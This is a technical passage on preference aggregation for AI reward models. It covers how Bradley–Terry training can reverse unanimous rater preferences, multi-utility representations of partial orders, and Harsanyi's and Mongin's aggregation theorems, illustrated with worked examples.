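A more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this under the Bradley–Terry loss for polynomial scores of any fixed degree $d$. Their example needs only three raters, two features and $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is four responses for a linear score and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

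In these theorems, each class of models has its own bad dataset, and a large enough model could fit any one of those datasets correctly. For example, Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear score can satisfy any consistent set of comparisons among at most $d+1$ responses in $d$ dimensions, if the features are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Reward models have many features, but they have to score far more than $d+1$ responses.

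Richer features also expose conflicts that no score can fit. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a win rate of two-thirds. No score can match all three results, but features too coarse to tell two of the responses apart would hide the conflict. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* separates the loss into a part due to missing distinctions and a part due to such cycles. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In experiments on three preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The unanimity order avoids cycles because comparisons that every consistent rater accepts can't form one.

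### Three repairs

One way to restore unanimity is to stop minimizing a loss. Ge and colleagues start from the Copeland rule and fill the ranking from the top. For each place, they consider the responses that some linear score could put there without violating any unanimous preference or changing the places already filled. They choose the one that wins the most majority contests. In the six-response example, this gives the majority's ranking, with H′ above H.

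The rule respects unanimity, and it reproduces the majority's preferences whenever a linear score can. It also puts a response at the top if most raters rank it first, and raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose. The requirement to respect unanimity has to be explicit because, as Ge and colleagues prove, any rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair will sometimes violate unanimity when its output has to be linear.

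Changing the loss to imitate another voting rule doesn't necessarily help either. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents smooth losses that imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the raters. When a model can't represent the ranking that a rule selects, the paper's guarantee covers only the best ranking the model can represent. Ge and colleagues found that the Kemeny rule itself can violate unanimity when its output has to be linear.

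The Copeland-based rule takes a lot of computation, since it may have to solve about two million small optimization problems for 2,000 responses. It also assumes that each rater's ranking follows some linear score in the given features. If no linear score respects all the unanimous pairs, the rule returns nothing, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out. Following the majority so closely may also be undesirable. Hollender and Kraiczy describe two groups of raters with different priorities, where a drop in one group's share from 51% to 49% would flip the result from that group's weights to the other's. They suggest a compromise may be better in many applications.

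Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have feature differences of the same length. The proof assumes linear raters, at least two of whom weight the features differently, and applies to a broad class of convex losses that includes Bradley–Terry. The guarantee covers every possible comparison, including pairs absent from the training data, but it doesn't ensure agreement with majorities.

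Developers can easily give all feature differences equal length by rescaling them before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this step alone gives formality a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of about 1.13, which puts H′ back above H. The reversal could return if there were many more disputed comparisons in other directions. Covering all directions evenly is harder, especially in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, and may require new labels. Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough.

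Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and the labels as given. They add a separate correction $\varepsilon_y$ to each response's score:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle + \varepsilon_y.$$

A linear program then finds the smallest total correction for which every unanimous preference holds by at least a fixed margin. It also enforces majority preferences, after dropping some to break any cycles. The program always has a solution, and it requires solving one optimization problem instead of many.

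The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, however, so a new response's score comes only from the linear part, which can still reverse unanimous preferences. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. This usually leads to fewer reversals and larger corrections, but some reversals may remain.

### How often it happens

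Nasipuri and colleagues also measured reversals on real preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for people who disagree. For each question, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time, used an existing text encoder to turn each of the 2,000 statements into a list of 768 features, and compared three linear scores. They did not use the corrections in this test.

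| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Correction plus charge for linear errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |

Bradley–Terry training reversed about one in 45 of the preferences that all five people shared. Other linear scores on the same features reversed far fewer, so the features alone can't explain most of those errors. The researchers evaluated each score on the same rankings they had fitted it to, so the table doesn't show how well the methods would do on new statements. Developers also usually train a reward model's features along with its final layer, and we can infer little from these results about how often such a model reverses a unanimous preference.

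Large panels seldom agree completely, so there are few unanimous preferences to reverse. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that these reversals matter more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One response can easily be better than another on all three, and if a reward model still ranks it lower, a conflict of values can't explain the ranking.

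### The case for a single score

Developers still have reasons to use a single score, which pools labels across responses and gives the policy a full ranking to train on. If the model is flexible enough and has enough data, that ranking also contains the whole unanimity order. A developer who only wants to avoid overruling the raters' shared preferences could keep the single score and test it on pairs where everyone agreed. An and colleagues list the Bradley–Terry loss as respecting unanimity, but this is safe to assume only when each response's score can be set independently of the others.

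A partial order would show which rankings the raters share, but developers would probably have to learn it from the same kind of features. They could fit a separate linear utility for each rater and rank one response above another when every fitted utility scores it higher. In the six-response example, this method recovers the preference for H′ because a linear utility can fit each rater's choices perfectly. But with a strict limit on the size of the weights, even one rater's fitted utility can be wrong, as Hollender and Kraiczy's single-rater example shows.

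An error in one rater's fitted utility would usually leave a unanimous pair unranked, and the same error in every rater's utility would reverse it. Errors can also make a disputed pair look unanimous, which is harder to notice because the order then ranks the pair instead of leaving it unranked. To check for both problems, developers would need to hold out some pairs that several raters had judged, then count how many unanimous pairs the fitted order reverses or leaves unranked and how many disputed pairs it ranks.

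## Representing a partial order by a set of utility functions

A language model samples its responses, so for any one prompt its policy is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses. To compare policies, a unanimity order has to rank lotteries as well as single responses. Economists have worked out when a set of utility functions can represent such an order, building on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for complete preferences.

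### Expected utility without completeness

Write $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ for the average utility under lottery $p$, and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ for the lottery that runs $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise. The independence axiom requires that mixing in a third lottery never changes a ranking. For every $r$ and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r.$$

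Continuity requires, roughly, that a ranking that holds throughout a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. Danan (2022) states in *Partial Utilitarianism* that a complete and transitive preference satisfies independence and continuity exactly when there is a single utility function $u$ such that $p \succsim q$ if and only if $\mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u]$.

Independence is plausible for lotteries over options but not for blends of them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's tastes satisfy it for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Here, an even mix of the blunt response A and the encouraging response B is a coin toss between them, not a single response that is half blunt and half encouraging.

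Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called completeness "very dubious" as an idealization, and Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". It can fail for one person as well as for a group. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about a polluted beach, where a full cleanup cost \$750,000 a year and a partial one \$250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% picked the full cleanup. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure that would make the two programs equally good, and only 12% gave answers that favored the full cleanup. Cailloux and Destercke take such reversals as a sign that people lack a clear preference between some pairs.

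If each rater maximizes expected utility, the raters' unanimity order satisfies every axiom in the theorem except completeness.

### Why the order has to cover lotteries

In the example of feedback on a weak short story, no single response beats the hedging response C for all three raters, but all three prefer a coin toss between A and B to C.

| Option | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
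| A (blunt) | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B (encouraging) | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| C (hedging) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Even mix of A and B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Any lottery between A and B that gives A a probability from one third to two thirds ranks above C, so no weighting of the three raters can put C first. Under any weighting, the even lottery scores higher than C. Its score is the average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of them must also score higher than C.

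Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, gives a similar example. A host must book a restaurant for a guest who may or may not want meat. One restaurant is good at vegetarian dishes, another at meat, and a third serves both badly. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but picking one of them at random is better than booking the third.

The gain exists only before the coin lands. When the policy happens to write A, rater 2 would still rather have had C.

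Ranking lotteries also takes more information than ranking responses. Suppose rater 2 had given C 7 points instead of 4. Rater 2 would still rank the responses B, C, A, D, so every choice between two responses would stay the same. But no mix of A and B would then beat C for all three raters, because any mix that rater 2 preferred to C would contain too little of A for rater 1 to prefer it.

### Aumann's single utility

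Aumann kept a single utility function and asked less of it. The function $v$ only has to follow the order wherever the order ranks something:

$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_p[v] > \mathbb{E}_q[v], \qquad p \sim q \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_p[v] = \mathbb{E}_q[v].$$

The average of the three raters' utilities has this property. So does any weighted average that gives every rater a positive weight.

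Such a function is enough for making a choice, because an option that maximizes $v$ is always undominated. Anything that beat it would have a higher $v$. Different functions can pick out different undominated options, and Evren credits Aumann with a partial converse. If the available lotteries form a shape with flat sides, as the lotteries over four responses do, every undominated lottery maximizes some such function. Aumann (1964) corrected a theorem in Aumann's first paper that was false as stated. The original theorem does hold when finitely many linear functions define the order, as they do for any finite panel of expected-utility maximizers.

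However, a single function cannot show which pairs the order leaves unranked. The average rating puts B 1.33 points above C, although rater 1 disagrees. Every rater scores A′, the version of A introduced earlier, above A, but the average gap is only 0.1 points. So no cutoff on the size of the gap separates the shared rankings from the disputed ones.

### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, recover the unranked pairs by using a set of utility functions. They prove that a reflexive and transitive relation over lotteries satisfies independence and continuity exactly when there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ such that

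$$p \succsim q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

It is easy to show that the unanimous preferences of a panel of expected-utility maximizers satisfy the axioms. More surprisingly, any partial order over lotteries that satisfies the axioms matches the unanimous preferences of some such panel, even if the order came from one indecisive person or a list of written criteria.

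With finitely many responses, the proof is mostly geometry. McCarthy and colleagues credit the method to Shapley and Baucells, who used it in 1998. With $n$ responses, a lottery is a list of $n$ probabilities, and the difference between two lotteries is a list of $n$ numbers that add up to zero. Replacing C with the even mix of A and B, for instance, is the change $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ -1,\ 0)$. Collect all the changes that the order favors, at every scale:

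$$K = \{\lambda (p - q) : \lambda > 0,\ p \succsim q\}.$$

Independence guarantees that only the direction of a change matters, and not the lottery it starts from. Suppose that $p' \succsim q'$ and that $p - q = \lambda(p' - q')$. Then $p + \lambda q' = q + \lambda p'$, and dividing by $1 + \lambda$ turns both sides into lotteries:

$$\frac{p + \lambda q'}{1+\lambda} \;=\; \frac{q + \lambda p'}{1+\lambda} \;\succsim\; \frac{q + \lambda q'}{1+\lambda}.$$

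The last step uses independence to replace $p'$ with $q'$. The first and last lotteries contain the same share of $q'$, so we can remove it by independence, which leaves $p \succsim q$.

Next, if the order favors two changes, it favors their sum. When $p \succsim q$ and $p' \succsim q'$, independence and transitivity give

$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 p' \;\succsim\; \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 p' \;\succsim\; \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 q'.$$

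$K$ is therefore a convex cone, meaning it contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. By continuity, it also contains its boundary.

If $p \succsim q$ does not hold for two lotteries $p$ and $q$, then the change $p - q$ lies outside $K$. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a list of $n$ numbers $u$ with $u \cdot k \ge 0$ for every $k$ in $K$ and $u \cdot (p - q) < 0$. We can treat these numbers as the utilities of the $n$ responses, so $u \cdot p$ is the expected utility of $p$. The function $u$ then respects every ranking in the order but gives $q$ a higher expected utility than $p$. The utility set contains one such function for every pair where $p \succsim q$ fails.

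A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has only finitely many responses, so the finite version of the proof covers it. With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem depends on how strong the continuity axiom is. Dubra and colleagues assume the whole relation is closed, which means that if $p_n \succsim q_n$ at every step of two converging sequences, the limits are ranked the same way. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker axiom, continuity along the line between two lotteries, is enough with finitely many outcomes but not with infinitely many.

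### What a utility set keeps and what it loses

Many different sets can represent the same order. Dubra and colleagues determined how much they can differ, and McCarthy and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $\operatorname{cone}(S)$ contain every sum of members of $S$ with nonnegative weights. Two sets $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{U}'$ represent the same order exactly when

$$\overline{\operatorname{cone}(\mathcal{U} \cup \text{constants})} = \overline{\operatorname{cone}(\mathcal{U}' \cup \text{constants})},$$

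where the bar adds any limits that are missing. Multiplying one rater's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them therefore changes nothing.

Adding a rater whose utility is a weighted average of the others' doesn't change the order either. Suppose a fourth rater's utilities are halfway between those of raters 1 and 2, at 5.5 for A, 5.5 for B, 4.5 for C and 1.5 for D. Whenever raters 1 and 2 both prefer one lottery to another, the fourth rater does too.

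For the same reason, the order does not depend on how many raters share a utility function. One hundred copies of rater 2 and one copy of rater 1 produce the same order as one of each. A developer who wants the number of raters to matter has to add something to the utility set, such as a set of acceptable weights on the raters.

The unanimity order over all lotteries preserves the raters' extreme views. In the story example, none of the three raters' utilities is a weighted sum of the other two, even after adding constants, so someone who knew the order could reconstruct all three utility functions, apart from their units and zero points. They couldn't tell how many people held each view, or whether other raters held views in between.

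The functions in a utility set don't have to belong to actual raters. To show that the order doesn't rank B at least as high as A, the proof might use the average of raters 1 and 3, which gives A 7 points and B 4.5, even though nobody on the panel has those utilities. In some cases even the smallest set isn't unique. If one rater has utilities $u$ and another has the opposite utilities $-u$, the order ranks two lotteries only when $u$ is equal for both. Replacing a third rater's utilities $v$ with $v + u$ would then leave the order unchanged.

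A utility set also doesn't show whether two options are unranked because people disagree or because one person is undecided. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gives each individual a set of utilities, and a person reserves judgment when two of their utilities conflict. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, also say that a partial order may represent the part of a person's preferences they are confident about. If a group ranks one option above another only when every member does, the group's order depends on the pooled set of all members' utilities. Two decisive raters who disagree therefore produce the same order as one rater who is torn between the same two utilities.

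### Utility sets without lotteries

If the order covers only single responses, a utility set is much easier to find. For each response $z$, define a function that gives 1 to every response at least as good as $z$ and 0 to the rest:

$$u_z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \succsim z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each alternative $z$, let $u_z(x) = 1$ if $x \succsim z$ and $0$ otherwise. If $x \succsim y$, then by transitivity every function that gives $y$ a 1 also gives $x$ a 1. If $x \succsim y$ fails, then $u_y$ gives $y$ a 1, by reflexivity, and $x$ a 0. These functions therefore represent any reflexive and transitive relation, without assuming independence or continuity.

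It is harder to make the functions continuous when there are infinitely many options, and to use only a few functions. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, obtained continuous and semicontinuous representations by a list of utilities for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, later found that the conditions for such representations are surprisingly weak, except when the set of utilities has to be finite.

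Without lotteries, however, the numbers mean very little. For the four responses to the story, the construction yields one useful function for each of A, B and C, which gives 1 to that response and 0 to the other three. The function for D gives 1 to all four responses, so it never affects a ranking. The three useful functions reproduce the unanimity order over single responses exactly. But they don't all rank the even mix of A and B above C, because the function for C gives the mix an expected utility of 0.

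No method could do better from those rankings alone. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, builds a cone directly from comparisons between options, without asking anyone about lotteries. For finitely many options, Aryal proves that all the utilities compatible with the comparisons agree on exactly the rankings the comparisons imply. The imaginary raters' utilities are among these, so a developer who knows only that everyone puts D last can't conclude that the coin toss beats C. To conclude that, the developer needs information about how strongly each rater prefers one response to another, which has to come from questions about lotteries or from assumptions about how people choose.

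### Strict preference and Evren's compact sets

Under Dubra and colleagues' rule, one lottery can rank strictly above another even if some utility functions in the set assign both the same expected utility. Suppose A⁻ is a version of A with a flaw that rater 1 doesn't notice, so the three raters give it 9, 1 and 4 points. The unanimity order ranks A above A⁻, but training a policy only on rater 1's utility doesn't favor A over A⁻. Maximizing one utility function in the set can therefore return a dominated response.

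Evren studies orders for which this can't happen. The utility set has to satisfy

$$p \succ q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] > \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U},$$

and two lotteries are tied only when every member gives them equal values. The set also has to be compact, which for finitely many responses means that it is bounded and contains all its limits. Evren shows that such a set exists when strict preferences satisfy independence and survive any small enough change to either lottery, along with some milder conditions on ties.

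This makes optimization simpler. If $\mathcal{U}$ is also convex and every mix of available lotteries is itself available, the undominated lotteries are exactly those that maximize some member of $\mathcal{U}$, so a developer could find each of them by maximizing one ordinary utility function. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues doesn't guarantee this. Maximizing one of their functions can return dominated lotteries, and when their set of functions isn't compact, some undominated lotteries may not maximize any function in it.

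Evren's rule leaves A and A⁻ unranked, even though two raters prefer A and the third is indifferent. Evren acknowledges that this is a normative disadvantage but considers it acceptable in exchange for a tool that is easier to use.

One might hope to keep the ranking of A over A⁻ and still have every member of a compact set respect it. Evren proves that this is impossible unless the order is complete or contains no strict preferences at all. The three raters show where the difficulty lies. Replace each rater's utility $u_i$ with

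$$u_i + \varepsilon\,(u_1 + u_2 + u_3), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon \le 1,$$

and include the functions for every such $\varepsilon$. Each function now gives some weight to every rater, so all of them strictly prefer A to A⁻, and together they still represent the original unanimity order. But the set isn't compact, because it comes arbitrarily close to $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ without containing them. Adding the missing functions would bring back rater 1's indifference.

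The choice between the two rules probably matters little for learned reward models. Fitted scores are rarely exactly equal, so a pair that one rater considers tied will usually get a small gap whose direction is determined by estimation error.

### How many utilities an order needs

A developer who wants to store or train on a partial order would prefer a small utility set. The order dimension of a partial order over single responses is the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreement gives exactly that order. The order in the story example has dimension 2. Rater 2 reverses Rater 1's ranking of A, B and C, and both put D last, so their two rankings produce the whole order.

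Rater 3 becomes necessary once the order covers lotteries. One such lottery yields A and B with probability 1/4 each and D with probability 1/2. Rater 1 values this lottery at 4 and C at 5, and rater 2 values them at 3 and 4, so both prefer C. Rater 3 prefers the lottery, valuing it at 4.25 and C at 4. Dropping rater 3 would therefore rank C above the lottery, although the full panel doesn't agree on that ranking.

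The order dimension can grow with the number of responses. Suppose there are three plain drafts $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and three polished drafts $b_1, b_2, b_3$. Everyone prefers each polished draft to the two plain drafts with a different number, and people disagree about every other pair. Because of this disagreement, the set of rankings must include one with $a_1$ above $b_1$ and one with $a_2$ above $b_2$. These can't be the same ranking, because every ranking has $b_1$ above $a_2$ and $b_2$ above $a_1$, which would create the cycle $a_1 > b_1 > a_2 > b_2 > a_1$. The same holds for any two of the numbers, so the order needs three rankings. With $n$ drafts of each kind, it needs $n$ rankings.

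For every unranked pair, one ranking must place the first response higher and another must place the second higher. A single ranking can meet several of these requirements unless, together with the order, they form a cycle. Finding the smallest number of rankings in general therefore means dividing the requirements into as few cycle-free groups as possible. This resembles coloring a map so that neighboring countries differ, which is easy to check for two colors and hard for three. There is a fast test for whether two rankings are enough. For any fixed number from three upwards, Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the question is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked for every order would also yield fast methods for many other problems for which none is known.

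Pruning a panel whose utilities are already known is much easier. For each rater, a linear program can check whether the rater's utility is a nonnegative combination of the others' plus a constant, and the developer can drop the rater if it is. The result has at most one function per rater. An order that doesn't come from a finite panel may need infinitely many utilities, and Evren notes that this can happen even with finitely many outcomes. With four responses, for example, the favored changes lie in three-dimensional space, where $K$ can be a round cone. No finite number of flat surfaces can enclose a round cone exactly, so a developer who wants a finite utility set has to approximate it.

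## Combining raters when the odds of outcomes are agreed

The unanimity order involves no trade-offs between raters' utilities, but a developer who wants a single reward has to make them. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few conditions, the only way to make these trade-offs is to take a weighted sum of the raters' utilities. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. This is reasonable when the outcomes are a policy's responses, because the policy determines how likely each response is.

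### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that every rater's preferences over lotteries and the developer's collective ranking satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The collective ranking must also respect the raters' agreement. One version of this requirement, Pareto indifference, is that the collective ranking ties two lotteries whenever every rater is indifferent between them. A stronger version, Pareto preference, is that the collective ranking places $p$ at least as high as $q$ whenever every rater does.

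Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that the collective utility function $u_0$ must then have the form

$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma,$$

where $\theta_i$ is rater $i$'s weight and $\gamma$ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Under Pareto preference, no weight has to be negative.

Rater $i$ favors a change $k$ in the probabilities when $u_i \cdot k \ge 0$. If $u_0$ were not a nonnegative combination of the raters' utilities plus a constant, then by the separating hyperplane theorem some change that every rater favors would lower the expected value of $u_0$. In the example of feedback on a weak short story, suppose a developer gives 5 points each to the blunt response A and the encouraging response B, 6 to the hedging response C, and 0 to D, which misreads the story. These scores match everything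 the raters agree on about single responses, but they rank C above a coin toss between A and B, although all three raters prefer the coin toss.

Pareto indifference alone is a weak condition. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if people's preferences are diverse enough, some linear combination of their utilities expresses any preference that satisfies the axioms. The three raters are diverse enough because no two different lotteries over the four responses leave all of them indifferent, so Pareto indifference rules out none of these preferences. For example, weights of −4, −5 and 6 on the raters' utilities give A, B and C −16 points each and D 5 points, which ranks D first even though every rater likes it least. Pareto preference excludes this ranking.

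Harsanyi's theorem is the best argument for training on one number, because it shows that a complete and coherent ranking that never overrules a unanimous panel must follow a weighted sum of the raters' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target for a reward model when users differ. It also acknowledges that its utilities are for single responses, while Harsanyi's are for lotteries. The theorem does not justify ordinary reward modeling, because Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, and that ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

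### Weights that stay fixed

Harsanyi's theorem applies to one panel with one set of preferences, so a developer could give rater 1 nearly all the weight on prompts about fiction and almost none on prompts about code, and still satisfy every condition on each prompt. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) discuss this problem, which the economist Amartya Sen raised, along with two others. Weights can be negative if the unanimity condition is too weak, and they can also fail to be unique. For example, if a fourth rater's utilities are halfway between those of raters 1 and 2, putting all the weight on the fourth rater gives the same ranking as splitting it equally between raters 1 and 2.

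Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, removes the dependence on one set of preferences by considering a rule that turns every possible list of utility functions into a collective ranking. The rule must satisfy Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that its ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities that raters assign to those two. If there are at least three responses and every collective ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the rule must use the same weights for every list. These weights are unique up to multiplication by a common positive number.

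The proof first shows that the names of the options don't matter. Suppose $x$ has the same utilities on one list of utility functions as $x'$ has on another, and $y$ has the same utilities on both. Mongin constructs a third list that matches the first on $x$ and $y$ and the second on $x'$ and $y$. On this third list, $x$ and $x'$ have identical utilities, so they tie by Pareto indifference. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule then ranks $x'$ against $y$ on the second list as it ranks $x$ against $y$ on the first. The rule therefore ranks vectors of utilities, such as $(9, 2, 5)$ for A and $(3, 8, 6)$ for B. Mixing two lotteries mixes their vectors, so this ranking also satisfies the expected utility axioms. It must therefore have a linear score, whose coefficients are the weights.

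A condition called anonymity makes the weights equal. It requires the collective ranking to stay the same when raters swap utility functions.

### The missing common scale

Equal weights mean little until someone has chosen the units for each rater's utilities. Doubling rater 1's utilities moves A to the top of the average ranking, as before. This is consistent with Mongin's theorem because the doubled utilities count as a different input.

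Mongin proves that if the collective ranking must stay the same whenever each rater's utilities are rescaled or shifted separately, one rater is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. This result needs a stronger unanimity condition, under which one rater's preference decides when no other rater objects. A rule that ignores units can't give weight to both sides of a conflict between raters. For example, moving from A to B lowers rater 1's utility by 6 points and raises rater 2's by 6 and rater 3's by 1, so the winner depends on the size of rater 1's units.

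The independence axiom already limits how a rule can compare people. Mixing two options with the same third option shrinks every rater's gain or loss by the same factor, so independence makes the collective ranking depend on gains and losses in common units, not on how well off anyone was to begin with. A rule that ranks options by their lowest rating violates independence. It ranks C, whose lowest rating is 4, above both A and B, whose lowest ratings are 2 and 3. But it ranks the even mix of A and B above C, because the mix gives every rater at least 5.

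The philosopher John Broome traces the theorems' assumption that such comparisons are possible to completeness, since a complete ranking has to cover pairs where one person gains and another loses. Mongin agrees that completeness matters but doubts that it is the only source of the assumption, because the rule also takes utility functions as input, not just preferences. In a footnote, he suggests trying a version of the theorem without completeness.

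People also disagree about what the utilities measure. Rater 1 gives A 9 points, C 5 and B 3. On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, this means that rater 1 is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. It doesn't follow that moving from C to A benefits rater 1 twice as much as moving from B to C. A rater who benefits equally from each step but enjoys gambling could have the same utilities. Sen therefore called Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem" rather than an argument for adding up welfare.

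Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a reply. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, $\sum_i w_i$, and then extends this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By the theorem, the extended ranking maximizes a weighted sum of the risk-based utilities. It has to agree with the welfare sum about certain outcomes, so there are increasing functions with

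$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) = \sum_i f_i(w_i).$$

If people's welfare levels can vary enough independently of one another, only straight lines with a common slope satisfy this equation. The risk-based utilities then measure welfare, up to a choice of units. But someone who thinks attitudes to gambling are unrelated to welfare can refuse to extend the ranking in this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that their argument doesn't show that other observers must weight everyone equally.

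A developer could fix the units by convention. Relative utilitarianism rescales each rater's utilities to run from 0 for the worst available response to 1 for the best, then adds them. In the story example, B gets 2.14, A 1.81, C 1.19 and D 0, and doubling rater 1's original utilities doesn't change these totals. But the ranking of A and B now depends on the other responses. If the developer adds an offensive response that rater 2 rates at −12 and the others rate the same as D, rater 2's preference for B over A covers a smaller part of the scale, and A moves ahead with 2.37 to B's 2.14. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from further axioms, one of which lets the planner ignore preferences over unavailable options. These axioms support a convention, but a developer still has to accept them as fair.

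### When raters are undecided

So far every rater has had a single utility function. But some raters can't decide between two responses, and a developer may have too few labels to determine the utilities of those who can. A set of utility functions can describe both situations.

Danan studies rules that take a utility set from each rater and return one collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible panel: Pareto indifference, independence of irrelevant alternatives, completeness, the independence axiom for lotteries, and non-triviality, which excludes rules that always tie all the options. The result holds without continuity and doesn't conflict with Mongin's theorem, which assumes that every rater is decisive.

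Mongin's argument fails because an undecided rater assigns each response a range of utilities rather than a single number, and the ranges for two responses don't determine the range for a mix of them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012) analyze this difference in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*. Suppose a rater is torn between giving A 9 points and B 3, and giving A 3 and B 9. Each response is worth anywhere from 3 to 9 points, but a coin toss between them is worth exactly 6 either way.

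Danan's proof uses the gap $u_i(x) - u_i(y)$, which takes a range of values as $u_i$ varies over rater $i$'s utility set. Given Pareto indifference and the two independence conditions, the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on the raters' ranges.

They also have the consequence that narrowing the ranges can't overturn a ranking. Take a single rater and suppose the rule ranks one option at least as high as another whenever the gap ranges from −6 to 6. Consider a chain of four options, $x_0$ to $x_3$, and a rater torn between four utility functions:

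| Utility function | Gap between $x_0$ and $x_1$ | Gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Gap between $x_2$ and $x_3$ | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Second | −6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |

Each step has a gap that ranges from −6 to 6, so the rule ranks $x_0$ at least as high as $x_1$, and so on down the chain. By transitivity it ranks $x_0$ at least as high as $x_3$, where the gap ranges from 6 to 18. Mixing $x_0$ and $x_3$ with the same lottery can shrink this gap to a third of its size, so the rule must give the same ranking when the gap ranges from 2 to 6.

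For any two options $x$ and $y$, we can widen every rater's range until it is symmetric around zero. A range from 2 to 6, for example, becomes −6 to 6. Swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change a symmetric range, so the rule can't favor either option. Completeness requires the rule to rank them, so it must tie them. Narrowing the ranges to the original ones preserves the ranking in both directions, so $x$ and $y$ are tied under the original ranges too. This holds for every pair and every panel, including pairs where all the raters strictly prefer $x$. The rule therefore ties everything, which contradicts non-triviality.

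Simple ways of completing the ranking show what goes wrong. Suppose one rater is torn between three opinions of drafts X, Y and Z.

| Draft | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A developer could rank each pair of options by the midpoint of the range of one's lead over the other. X's lead over Y and Y's lead over Z both range from −2 to 3, with a midpoint of 0.5, so X beats Y and Y beats Z. But X's lead over Z ranges from −4 to 1, with a midpoint of −1.5, so Z beats X and the ranking is a cycle.

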